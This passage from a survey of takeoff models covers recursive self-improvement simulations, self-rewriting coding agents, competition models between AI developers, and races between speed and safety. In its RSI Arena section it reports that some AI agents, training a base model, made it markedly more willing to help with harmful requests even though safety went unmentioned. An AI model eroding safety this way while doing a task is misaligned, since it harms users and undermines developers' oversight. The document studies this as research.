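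The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) has since modelled this search on a tree in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. He points out that the number of programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, and that nearly all of these programs crash or loop for ever. In his model, each AI writes successors with certain probabilities, humans decide how much computing power each successor gets, and no lineage returns to an earlier program. He calls the share of computing power an AI receives its fitness, and proves that fitness need not rise over time. In the simplest example, each program can write only one successor, which is worse than the program that wrote it.

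Harris can guarantee improvement by also assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of faithful copies of itself. The population then concentrates on the fittest designs that can be reached from the starting program, which may not be the fittest that exist. niplav's code has a cruder safeguard, in which the AI keeps its current design whenever the search finds nothing better. Without such a safeguard, a model may show decline instead of takeoff.

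The AI in niplav's model also knows the exact value of every design it looks at, without using any resources to work it out. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) shows that this assumption can leave out a lot of computation. Wang simulated up to about a million programs, most of which could write between 10 and 100 others, and let a new program take over only if it had a better score. The search was fast, and doubling the number of programs added only a roughly constant number of steps. But the score measured how many steps a program was from the best one, and Wang had to calculate it in advance, which took longer than checking every program would have.

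### Projects that speed up other projects

*Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, simulates a whole civilisation and has no single number for intelligence. It is written in NetLogo, a free program for building agent-based models. The civilisation works on research projects, each of which is a list of tasks of various types. When it finishes a project, the program picks a random set of task types and draws a random speed for each. If the new speed is faster than the current best, the civilisation does that type of task at the new speed from then on. Finished projects also make new types of task possible.

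The model includes several forms of diminishing returns. Harder projects need exponentially more tasks, civilisation finishes the easy projects first, and the faster it already does a task, the less likely a newly drawn design is to be faster. But each finished project also speeds up later ones and makes others available, some of them easy.

In most runs, the number of finished projects grew exponentially or faster. Sometimes it grew at a steady exponential rate and then turned almost vertical, even on a logarithmic chart. The share of tasks that research had sped up rose unevenly but roughly linearly from 0 to 100 per cent, so an observer watching that share would have had little warning of the sudden acceleration in finished projects.

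The settings on the screen had surprisingly little effect on the shape of the curve, though they changed how long everything took. Kokotajlo expected much slower progress when he stopped research effort from growing with technology, but the curves still turned vertical. They did so even when he made a substantial share of tasks unaffected by technological improvement. He had made only a handful of runs and hadn't compared them systematically. His main worry was that the result might depend on the probability distributions he had hastily chosen for generating projects, which the user can't adjust on the screen.

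### One line of code, three kinds of growth

A simplified version of the model, with only one type of task, shows that this worry is justified. Each finished project draws a random speed, and civilisation keeps the highest so far and finishes projects at a rate proportional to it. The rows below differ only in the distribution from which speeds are drawn. The speeds shown are typical values, scaled so that the first project scores roughly 1.

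| What the program draws | Best speed after 100 projects | After 10,000 projects | Growth in finished projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds, from an exponential distribution | 5 | 10 | slightly faster than linear |
| Times per task, from an exponential distribution | 100 | 10,000 | exponential |
| Speeds, with a chance of 1/√s of exceeding any speed s | 10,000 | 100 million | singular |

The first two rows use the same distribution and differ only in whether the programmer applied it to the speed of a task or to the time it takes. In the third row, very good results are rare, but common enough that the record grows with the square of the number of projects. This is the power rule with a returns exponent of 2, although the programmer never set that exponent. The assumption that decides the result is now in the landscape instead of the exponent, where it is harder to spot because it looks like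 a technical detail about random numbers.

A landscape can also rule out an explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes a search in which gaining some capabilities makes others possible. A more intelligent agent is better at choosing which capabilities to pursue, but every agent has to confirm each one with a test that takes a fixed time, and the landscape alone determines how many tests are needed. If 50 tests must be run in sequence and each takes a week, no agent can finish in less than 50 weeks. The paper acknowledges that real intelligence also includes abstraction, which could shrink the search. The number of tests would then depend on the agent too.

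Other modellers set a limit on how good a design can get. The simulation in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) represents an agent as a list of components, each either right or wrong, and a task succeeds only if all the components it needs are right. With 100 components, 20 of them wrong, and five needed per task, an agent succeeds 33 per cent of the time. Correcting ten raises this to 59 per cent, and correcting the other ten raises it to the maximum of 100 per cent. This limit is reasonable for the paper's purpose of comparing ways of searching, but the simulation would be a poor basis for asking how far a takeoff could go, because the limit is assumed from the start.

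### Programs that rewrite their own code

Since 2025 modellers have been able to look at real searches. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which is based on Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but tests whether a change helps instead of requiring a proof. Its coding agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and archives every version that can still edit code. It usually picks high-scoring versions with few descendants to modify next, but any version in the archive has some chance of being picked.

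After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The improved code also helped a different language model, which went from 19 to 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench. The agents could not change the underlying language model or the procedure for choosing which version to modify next.

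Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents. A rule like niplav's, which accepts only improvements, would have abandoned that line. Some of the dips may be due to chance, since the score of an agent that solves 40 per cent of 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points. But when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each version built only on the latest working one, a bad change made later improvement harder and the system did worse overall. In another comparison, the original agent made all the modifications. Progress began well and then tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements.

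Later systems differ mostly in how they choose which version to build on. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), one of them judges a version by how well its descendants perform. This fits Harris's mathematics, in which a design's long-run success depends more on its descendants than on its own score.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* gives modellers a complete count of failed rewrites, which is less common. In eight days, its AIDE² system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. In two repeat runs, the system accepted only two rewrites in one and four in the other.

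These counts are weak evidence that later versions built on earlier ones. If all 100 agents in a run, including the first, were independent draws from one pool of designs, the run would still set about four new records on average, and the three real runs averaged 4.3. The timing in the longest run is better evidence, because five of its records came after step 25, where independent draws would give about 1.3. The grades are also noisy, and a single lucky one can mislead the rest of the search, because the agent that gets it becomes the version that every later proposal edits.

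### Ten agents and one base model

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents train a model instead of rewriting an agent's code. Ten agents each got the same untuned language model and 144 hours to turn it into a useful assistant. Each had up to 1,000 hours of processor time and chose its own data and methods. The paper measured the results against the finished assistant that the chip company NVIDIA had made from the same base model. Across 12 benchmarks, the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant, while the weakest closed 32 per cent.

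In niplav's model, a wider search always finds a design at least as good as a narrower one would. In RSI Arena, processor time had almost no correlation with benchmark progress. One agent stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 hours of processor time, and closed 41 per cent of the gap, as did an agent that used 999 hours of processor time. Each agent ran only once, so these results can't establish that effort is unimportant, but they don't support a simulation in which the search's reach depends on computing power alone.

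Some of the models also became less safe. On a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, three of the ten scored between 31 and 44, compared with 17 for the base model. The instructions had not mentioned safety. Representing this requires at least two values for each design, one for capability and one for safety, but niplav's landscape gives each design only one.

Huang and colleagues began a second round eleven days after the start of the first, giving each agent three more days and the votes people had cast on its model's answers. The best result rose to 87 per cent, but the median agent gained only two points and one lost 18 points. That agent's model also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, going from 2.6 to 24.5 on the same test. In both rounds, the agents trained a separate, smaller model and did not change themselves, so neither round closed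 the self-improvement loop.

### Reading a landscape from its first rounds

The first round usually brings most of the gain. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoBench*, gave five AI models 24 hours at a time to improve another agent by training it and rewriting its harness, the code that connects it to its tools. In runs that made progress, the first version the models tested typically brought about three quarters of the total improvement. The first rise was the largest in 25 of 28 runs. *The Trinity* (2026) reports that an agent's average score on unfamiliar tests rose from 42.1 to 64.1 over four rounds, with about 70 per cent of the rise in the first round.

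The starting point could explain much of why returns seem to diminish quickly in these experiments. All of them began with a weak system and let it catch up with methods that people had already published. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents tried to improve training algorithms that already worked. On a scale where the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result is 1, the strongest system reached 0.25. Of the submissions that changed anything, more than half did not change how the model learns. The early, steep part of the curve may therefore measure how quickly an agent can catch up with published methods, while a takeoff depends on progress beyond them.

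The experiments give good evidence that the landscape is rugged. In one CoEvoBench run, newly trained weights solved five more tasks than the original model. After a change to the harness, the same weights solved four fewer than the original, and retraining turned that loss into a gain of four. A simulation that adds up separate scores for each component would not capture this interaction. *RSI-Env* (2026) also found trade-offs between areas when it let an updated agent carry on the research itself. The agent's score on a test of factual knowledge rose from 82 to 85 to 88 per cent, but improvements on target tests sometimes came with losses elsewhere.

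Two rounds reveal much less about what lies further ahead. The best agent in RSI Arena scored 76 in the first round and 87 in the second. If each gain is the same fraction of the one before, progress stops at about 89. If every further round adds another 11 points, the agent overtakes NVIDIA's version in round four. If the agent has reached one of niplav's plateaus, its score will stay near 87 for an unknown time and then jump. All three patterns fit the data exactly. The data are also uneven, since the second round was half as long and most of the rise came from a single benchmark. The measurements can help a modeller set how often a redesign fails and how large an ordinary gain is. They provide almost no information about how common exceptionally good designs are, which determined whether growth in the table was linear or singular.

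More rounds would help only with the right comparison. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes that self-improvement counts as recursive only if each successor can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger one with the same resources. The AIDE² team ran a similar test, in which one of the improved agents and a human-designed agent each ran the improvement loop three times from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and results varied too much between runs to show which agent was better at running the loop. The team judged that it would cost too much to do enough further runs to find out.

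## Simulating several developers that compete or share results

Growth rules and design searches describe how one AI system improves. A simulation with two or more developers must also specify how one developer's progress affects the others. That progress can take something from them, such as chips or customers, or give them something, such as a method they can copy. Two models from 2026 each focus on one of these effects. In one, a single AI leaves all the others behind, while in the other, developers that could not take off alone do so together.

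### A fixed resource that goes to the strongest

The first model is by Nathan Langley. In *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, written under the name ninjahawk, Langley concluded from the model that one dominant intelligence will inevitably emerge in the long run wherever agents can improve themselves. Langley withdrew part of this conclusion in a self-published paper in May 2026.

The model uses two equations. The first divides a fixed resource among the agents, and the second turns each agent's share into growth:

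share of agent i = S_i^α / (sum of S^α over all agents)

dS_i/dt = (share of agent i) × S_i^(1 − β)

S is capability, and α sets how strongly the division favours capable agents. If α is 0, every agent gets the same share. An agent twice as capable as another gets twice as much if α is 1 and four times as much if α is 2. The second equation is the familiar power rule with a returns exponent of 1 − β, where β has the same role as in Jones's equation for research. β is positive while capability is low but turns negative above a certain threshold, so the exponent exceeds 1 and growth becomes singular.

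This set-up contains five assumptions:

1. One number describes each agent's capability, and every agent follows the same growth rule.
2. The total resource is fixed, so one agent's gain is another's loss.
3. Capability alone determines who gets the resource.
4. Returns to capability switch from diminishing to increasing at the threshold.
5. No agent learns anything from another.

A little algebra shows how much they settle in advance. Dividing the second equation by S_i gives each agent's percentage growth rate, which is proportional to S_i^(α − β). The ratio between a leader and a follower therefore changes at this rate:

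d ln(S₁/S₂)/dt = (S₁^(α − β) − S₂^(α − β)) / (sum of S^α)

Below the threshold, the leader grows at a faster rate than the follower only if α is greater than β. Suppose the leader's capability is 2, the follower's is 1 and β is 0.5. With α = 1, the leader grows at 47 per cent per unit of time and the follower at 33 per cent. With α = 0.3, the leader grows at 39 per cent and the follower at 45 per cent, so the follower grows faster even though it receives less of the resource. Above the threshold, β is negative, and the leader grows faster even when α is 0.

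### What the runs add to the equations

In 200 runs with ten agents each, the initial leader won every time. This was almost inevitable because, without random shocks, two agents that follow the same rule would have to become equal before one could overtake the other, and they would then stay equal. The runs are a good check on the code, but they provide no further evidence about AI. Langley's paper, which also fits the model to benchmark scores, describes the model's structure as close to tautological.

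After 6.8 units of time, a leader that had crossed the threshold was 19 million times as capable as its rival, compared with 1.55 times when nobody crossed. The size of the first ratio means little, because it depends on the cap the modeller chose for capability. The program needs a cap because capability above the threshold would otherwise become infinite in a finite time. Once the leader reaches the cap, the ratio is the cap divided by the rival's capability, so a cap ten times higher would make the lead ten times larger.

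ninjahawk then tried to find conditions in which nobody dominates. Random shocks often changed the winner. An agent with a 10 per cent head start won 74 per cent of runs at a moderate noise level and 47 per cent at the highest. The post reported that one agent still came to dominate in every run, a claim that Langley's paper later corrected. Shocks that multiply capability also compound over time, so they can drive two equal agents apart without any self-improvement at all.

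Giving each of two agents its own resource did not keep them equally capable either. After 15 units of time, the leader was about 1,100 times as capable as the other, compared with 265,000 times when they shared everything. This gap follows from the fourth assumption, because the agent that crosses the threshold first grows faster whether or not anyone is competing with it. ninjahawk, however, presents it as a surprise that revises the earlier view that rivals can coexist in separate niches. The weaker agent keeps its entire resource in this run, so a modeller would have to add a rule that lets a more capable agent control or take what belongs to another before calling the outcome dominance.

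The coalition runs are the least convincing. Eight agents, each with a capability of 1, pooled their strength against an outsider with 1.1. The coalition won 88 per cent of the resource and divided it equally, so each member got 11 per cent. The outsider got 12 per cent and crossed the threshold first. When shares are proportional to capability, the nine agents would have had the same shares without a coalition. The members didn't exchange research results or give all their resources to one member, so the experiment leaves out the main reasons for forming a coalition. A full merger of two agents did stop the outsider from reaching the threshold.

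Newcomers had a chance only early on. When they appeared at a rate of one per unit of time, the incumbent survived in 48 per cent of runs. Once the incumbent had crossed the threshold, a newcomer needed three times the incumbent's original capability to compete, and about two units of time later it needed more than 2,000 times that capability. This result, too, depends on the assumption that newcomers can copy nothing from the agents already there.

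### When research gets harder as it advances

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, starts from a single development process and asks when a small improvement in AI leads to further ones. Capability, x, runs from 0 today to a ceiling of 1, which stands for everything the present research methods can achieve. In words, the growth rule is:

speed of improvement = baseline pace × (1 − x)² × boost from AI assistance

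The middle term makes research harder as capability nears the ceiling, which Burtsev calls the hardening of the frontier. Halfway to the ceiling, the same effort produces a quarter of the progress it did at the start. The boost depends on how capable AI was one generation time earlier, and Burtsev calls this interval the delay.

Whether a small gain amplifies depends on the reproduction number:

R = χa / σ

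Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder. At x = 0.5, σ is 4 and χ is nearly 1. If a is 6, then R is about 1.5, so a small gain raises research productivity by more than it raises difficulty. As x approaches 1, σ rises without limit and R falls to zero, so no takeoff lasts forever in this model.

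Doubling the budget speeds up both the gains and the hardening, and leaves R unchanged. A laboratory can therefore progress very fast even when R is below 1, or slowly when it is above 1. However many researchers and chips a developer adds, a small extra gain cannot grow at a rate higher than ln R divided by the delay. With a delay of six months and an R of 2, the gain doubles every six months at best. With the same delay and an R of 1.06, doubling takes at least about six years, and an observer could easily miss that the process had become self-amplifying. Ord had shown that a fixed delay rules out a singularity, and this formula also gives a maximum growth rate.

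Burtsev ran the model with a six-month delay and five feedback strengths. In the model, AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, corresponds to x = 0.5, and ASI, meaning AI far above human level, corresponds to x = 0.8. The peak values of R below follow from the formula.

| Feedback strength a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
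| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback that never becomes self-amplifying still brings ASI forward by 22 years. In the third row, R is above 1 only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well before AGI, but this brief period brings ASI forward by 71 years in all.

The two ends of the table depend heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured. Burtsev took the 24 years to AGI from surveys of experts, but the 72-year gap without feedback comes from squaring the term (1 − x) and placing ASI at 0.8. If progress slowed in direct proportion to the remaining distance, with AGI still at year 24, that gap would be 32 years.

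The estimate of 0.45 years is based on the assumption that computing power is never short. In a separate exercise, Burtsev supposes that ASI needs 100 times the computing power of AGI and that the supply grows by about a quarter each year. The transition could then take 0.45 years only if, when AGI arrived, the world already had about 90 times the computing power AGI needs. If the world had eight times what AGI needs, the transition would take about ten years.

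### Developers that take off only together

The network version gives each developer its own reproduction number and adds numbers for how much one developer's gains contribute to another's research. These numbers form a matrix. Its largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the group's gains eventually multiply, replaces R.

Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so neither can sustain amplification alone. Suppose also that each point one developer gains leads to a gain of 0.5 points for the other, and that research is fast enough for the delay to set the pace. If both gain one point, then one loop later each gains 0.7 points from its own earlier gain and 0.5 from the other's, or 1.2 in total. After another loop, each gains 1.44. If the transfer is 0.2 instead, the total is 0.9 and the gains die away. Together, the developers can sustain amplification once the transfer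 exceeds 0.3, because the total is then above 1.

Transfer between the developers raises the group's number only if it goes both ways. If the second developer copies from the first but gives nothing back, the group's number stays at 0.7 however much the second developer copies. With transfers of 0.5 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, the group's number is about 0.92.

By the same arithmetic, if only the first developer gains a point, one loop later it has 0.7 points and its rival has 0.5, so its lead has shrunk to 0.2. Both developers accelerate as the gap between them closes. Two isolated developers with reproduction numbers of 1.2 would accelerate just as fast, but a one-point lead would grow to 1.2. An aggregate model that recorded only the common rate of 1.2 would not show whether a lead shrinks or grows.

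Burtsev compares three invented networks. In the closed case, three laboratories improve mostly by themselves, and the leader starts exactly at the boundary, with a reproduction number of 1. In the open case, all three laboratories have reproduction numbers below 1 but share a great deal. In the global case, rival blocs work harder and exchange less, and a new idea takes longer to reach a rival bloc.

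| Network | Research effort | Delay in years | Years to first AGI | Years to first ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.40 | 16.53 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 12.58 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 13.42 | 4.45 |

The open network reaches ASI first, with the least effort, which shows that sharing can matter more than effort. But the comparison isn't a fair test of openness, because effort, delay and all the transfers change from one row to the next. Measuring what sharing contributes would require varying the transfers and holding everything else fixed.

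The network also rules out lasting dominance by assumption. All developers have the same ceiling, so a leader slows down as it approaches and the others eventually catch up. Competition is represented only by a higher setting for research effort, so developers don't compete for chips or customers.

### Chips that only one can use, ideas that all can use

Economists call a resource rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Chips are rival, unlike training methods. Langley's agents divide a rival resource without sharing knowledge. Burtsev's agents only share knowledge, so neither model tests the other's conclusion.

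Adding developers has different effects when they compete and when they share results. In the formula ninjahawk fitted to the simulated runs, the time until one agent is ten times ahead rises almost in proportion to the number of agents. Going from two agents to ten makes it about 4.7 times as long, which makes sense when more agents have to divide the same resource. In Burtsev's network, two developers with reproduction numbers of 0.7 each and mutual transfers of 0.1 reach 0.8 together, and ten reach 1.6. That increase assumes every newcomer has something to teach each of the others. If ten developers keep making the same discovery, transfers should fall as the group grows.

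A middle case appears in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of agreements to pause AI development. The follower advances by its own research and by copying. In the simplest version its own research adds a constant amount, a, each month, and copying closes a fixed fraction, δ (delta), of the gap. If the leader advances at a constant speed ν (nu), the gap settles at:

(ν − a) / δ

If the leader gains 5 points a month, and a follower gains 1 point by itself and closes a tenth of the gap by copying, the follower settles 40 points behind. If the leader speeds up to 10 points a month, the gap widens to 90.

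Copying also makes a lead last longer than its size in months suggests. Gan sets the follower six months behind, but the follower needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. To match both figures, copying has to close 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The six and twelve months are judgments from a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 81 per cent is derived from those judgments, not measured.

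Adding Gan's copying term to Langley's growth equation puts both effects into one model. When two developers are nearly level, the leader's percentage lead widens only if:

(α − β) × g > δ

where g is the current growth rate. The left side is the advantage that the leader gets from being ahead, and the right side is the speed at which the follower copies. Take δ as 10.6 per cent a month and α as 1. With β at 0.5, below the threshold, the lead widens only if capability is growing by more than about 21 per cent a month. With β at −0.3, the value in one of the threshold runs, 8 per cent is enough. The same two laboratories can therefore converge while progress is slow and diverge when it speeds up.

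Singular growth eventually satisfies this condition, but possibly very late. In the earlier example with a returns exponent of 1.5, the leader's capability goes from 1 to infinity in four years. A second developer that starts 10 per cent behind, with its own separate resources and no copying, has 68 per cent of the leader's capability at year three and 10 per cent at year 3.9. If it copies at 10.6 per cent a month, it has about 99 per cent at year three and 97 per cent at year 3.9. With copying, the leader's percentage lead starts to widen only in the last nine and a half months, and stays small until the last few weeks. Any realistic minimum generation time would probably stop the singular growth before the leader gained a large lead.

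### What real developers have done so far

So far, real developers have moved closer together. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top and tenth-ranked models fell by 53 per cent, and the gap between the top and fiftieth fell by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't shrink only because the same few companies released more models.

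Developers also improved more in categories, such as coding or mathematics, where they were further behind the best rival. For every ten points further behind, a developer's next release gained 4.8 points more in that category, after controlling for differences between developers, categories and quarters. The estimate was positive for ten of the twelve developers with enough releases to measure.

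That 48 per cent measures catching up from any cause, so a simulation can't simply use it as the copying rate. In Raman and colleagues' theoretical model, diminishing returns produce convergence without any copying. A follower can catch up because it learns from the leader or because the leader has reached harder problems, and secrecy would stop only the first. The ratings also depend on what voters notice, and most of the period came before AI did much of the research. The data are therefore weak evidence about what happens beyond a threshold, though they are good evidence against a model in which leaders already pull away.

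The developers' overall ratings converged, but their strengths still differed by category. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer's result was either above what its overall strength would predict in every quarter or below it in every quarter. A model that gives each developer a single capability number leaves out these specialities, which are one reason several developers might survive side by side.

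### Improving oneself or trading

Developers also affect one another through markets. In an older model, an AI divides its effort between improving its own software and earning money to buy hardware. Its intelligence, I, depends on both:

I = H^a × S^b

H is hardware and S is now software. Each grows in proportion to the intelligence applied to it. The sum a + b serves as the returns exponent, with the same threshold at 1. The AI does best when it spends b / (a + b) of its effort on software, so if a and b are equal, it works for money half the time.

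Higher wages and cheaper hardware make the AI grow faster without changing this division of effort, but that result is peculiar to the formula and isn't a finding about AI. Borrowing does change the division, because money can buy hardware but not the AI's own software. An AI with enough credit therefore buys hardware with borrowed money and puts all its own effort into software.

The model has one AI in a market whose prices it cannot affect, but it suggests where several AIs would converge or diverge. Everyone can buy better chips, so progress in hardware spreads through trade. If developers keep their software secret, a lead in software can compound. If they license it, anyone with enough money can assemble a leading system. But when several developers bid for a limited supply of chips, prices rise and one developer's purchases again leave less for the others, as in Langley's model.

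Trade also changes who counts as a competitor. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses a growth rule with a returns exponent of 2, under which a bigger economy grows faster in percentage terms. If two isolated economies start at 60 and 40, and the growth rate is set so that the larger one's output becomes infinite after 30 years, the larger produces 94 per cent of their combined output by year 29. But if a country with 25 per cent of world output isolates itself while the rest trade freely, the rest act as one economy with 75 per cent and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world this way, a country would need more than half of world output, either alone or combined with its allies.

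Forethought finds copying a stronger objection than trade to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. The author tentatively concludes that the country could do so only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That would be difficult because its own companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. A simulation that treats the country as one developer would leave out this conflict between the government and its companies.

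### What a fuller model would need

A fuller model would track rival inputs, which only one developer can use at a time, separately from shared ones. Chips, electricity and skilled staff would go to whoever could pay for them, and their total supply would grow at its own pace. Research results would spread with a delay, and a developer would need enough chips to use what it had copied, so that a tiny laboratory couldn't match the leader just by reading its papers.

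The copying rate should depend on developers' decisions about whether to publish, sell access to a model or tighten security, and they are likely to decide differently when they are ahead. In the condition above, a leader that halves δ halves the growth rate it needs to start pulling away. But in Burtsev's network it also loses whatever its rivals would have given back. A leader therefore has to choose between faster progress across the field and a larger lead, and neither of the original models includes that choice.

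The simulation should let individual training runs fail and let coalitions pool results, back one member or refuse to sell to the leader. A modeller can also run it with a shared ceiling, then a separate ceiling for each developer, and then no ceiling, to see whether dominance depends on that choice.

The program should also record each lead both as a ratio of capabilities and as a number of months. A developer six months behind has 89 per cent of the leader's capability if both developers' capabilities grow by 2 per cent a month, and 33 per cent if they grow by 20 per cent a month. The lead is six months in both cases, so when a government trigger like the earlier one is activated would again depend on the choice of measure.

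## Letting developers choose between speed and safety

To simulate a developer's decision, a modeller has to specify the options, how good each option is for the developer given what rivals do, and how the developer picks one. In most models of AI races, a developer can either work carefully or cut corners and go faster. Several later studies build on the version in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019).

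### The rules of the race

Two developers each need W rounds of safe work to build a dominant AI system. In every round, each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. A safe developer pays a cost c and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances at speed s, so with s = 1.5 it finishes in two thirds of the time. Each round, their products bring in income b, which they divide in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and they split it if they tie.

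A developer that cuts corners on safety risks losing that round's income if someone discovers the unsafe work, and losing everything it has earned if a disaster occurs. The probability of disaster rises with the developer's share of unsafe rounds and reaches p if it is never safe.

Developers follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. They don't calculate which is best. The program holds a population of 100 players, and now and then one of them compares its average payoff with another's and may copy that player's strategy:

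probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

If β is 0, a player copies another with a probability of 50 per cent, whatever either earns. If β is 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 10 more with a probability of 73 per cent. Players also switch strategy at random on rare occasions, and the program calculates how much of the time each strategy prevails in the long run.

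### Two thresholds

When the prize is near and much larger than the income from each round, b and c have little effect. The table shows the expected share of the prize per W rounds with s = 1.5.

| Developer and rival | Formula | p = 20% | p = 60% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe against safe | s(1 − p) | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
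| Unsafe against unsafe | s(1 − p)/2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than s(1 − p)/2, which gives the first threshold:

p > 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent for s = 1.5

Safe conduct spreads more easily than unsafe conduct if it pays more for a player who is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. That requires 1/2 + 0 to be greater than s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, which gives the second:

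p > 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent for s = 1.5

When the risk is below 33 per cent, developers all earn more if they all cut corners, and unsafe conduct spreads. Above 78 per cent, they all earn more if they are all safe, and safe conduct spreads. Between these thresholds, they would all earn more if they were all safe, but unsafe conduct takes over. At a risk of 60 per cent, for example, two safe developers earn 0.50 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.30 each. Yet a developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does: 0.60 instead of 0.50 against a safe rival, and 0.30 instead of nothing against an unsafe one.

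Conditional safety doesn't help here, because the unsafe rival is already ahead when the other developer reacts, and it stays ahead. Adding developers makes the problem worse. The first threshold stays at 33 per cent, but the second rises to 88 per cent with three developers and 94 per cent with five, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them acts unsafely and wins.

### Where regulation does harm

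In the middle region, a rule that enforces safety raises every developer's payoff. At higher risks the rule is unnecessary, and at lower risks it makes developers worse off. At a risk of 20 per cent, for example, each gets 0.50 instead of 0.60. Han (2022) reports in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that punishing all unsafe work causes this loss. Punishing only developers who had voluntarily promised to be safe avoids the loss and still reduces unsafe work in the middle region.

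The low-risk region depends on how the model counts payoffs. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones, but they get it sooner. Han and colleagues average payoffs over rounds, so finishing sooner counts as earning more. If the program instead added up the prize from each race, any risk would make mutual safety better. The first threshold would fall to zero and the second to 67 per cent. Averaging makes sense if the winner can go straight on to another race, but a race for lasting dominance is not followed by another. The copying rule has the same weakness, because players can learn which strategy wins only if there are many races.

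The model includes only developers, so "better for everyone" means better for the developers. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a disaster hurts the safe rival too. When the prize was near, this did not change the thresholds, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize. Adding a public that bears some of the damage would shrink the range of conditions under which cutting corners on safety is best.

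When the prize is far off, income from each round matters most and the advice can reverse. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of discovery, mutual safety yields a higher payoff only when the risk of disaster exceeds 50 per cent, but conditional safety already spreads above 25 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in cases like this. However, their payoff table leaves out the disaster risk for a conditionally safe developer that copies an unsafe rival, even though that developer cuts corners in nearly every round. Including that risk would raise the 25 per cent threshold to 50, removing the gap between the two thresholds.

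### Races on an uneven network

In the basic model, any player can race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts players on networks, where they race and copy only their neighbours, and keeps only the two unconditional strategies. On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, almost nothing changes. On scale-free networks, where most players have a few links and some hubs have very many, unsafe conduct becomes much rarer in races for a near prize. The middle region shrinks but does not disappear.

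A hub's influence on its neighbours can explain this. If the risk is 50 per cent and a hub has 20 safe neighbours, the hub earns 15 by being unsafe and 10 by being safe. But neighbours copy successful hubs, and once they are all unsafe too, the hub earns only 7.5.

The benefit almost vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours. It therefore depends on the best-connected players, or hubs, getting higher payoffs simply because they take part in more races. The researchers also made hubs permanently safe, which spread safety further. When the prize was distant, doing this to one player in a thousand was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where risk-taking would have produced higher payoffs. Networks of this size could represent the wider technology industry, but only a handful of developers train frontier AI systems.

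### What people did in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is a rare test of such a model against human behaviour. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, 340 completed the experiment. Each person ran a company in a race against one other participant.

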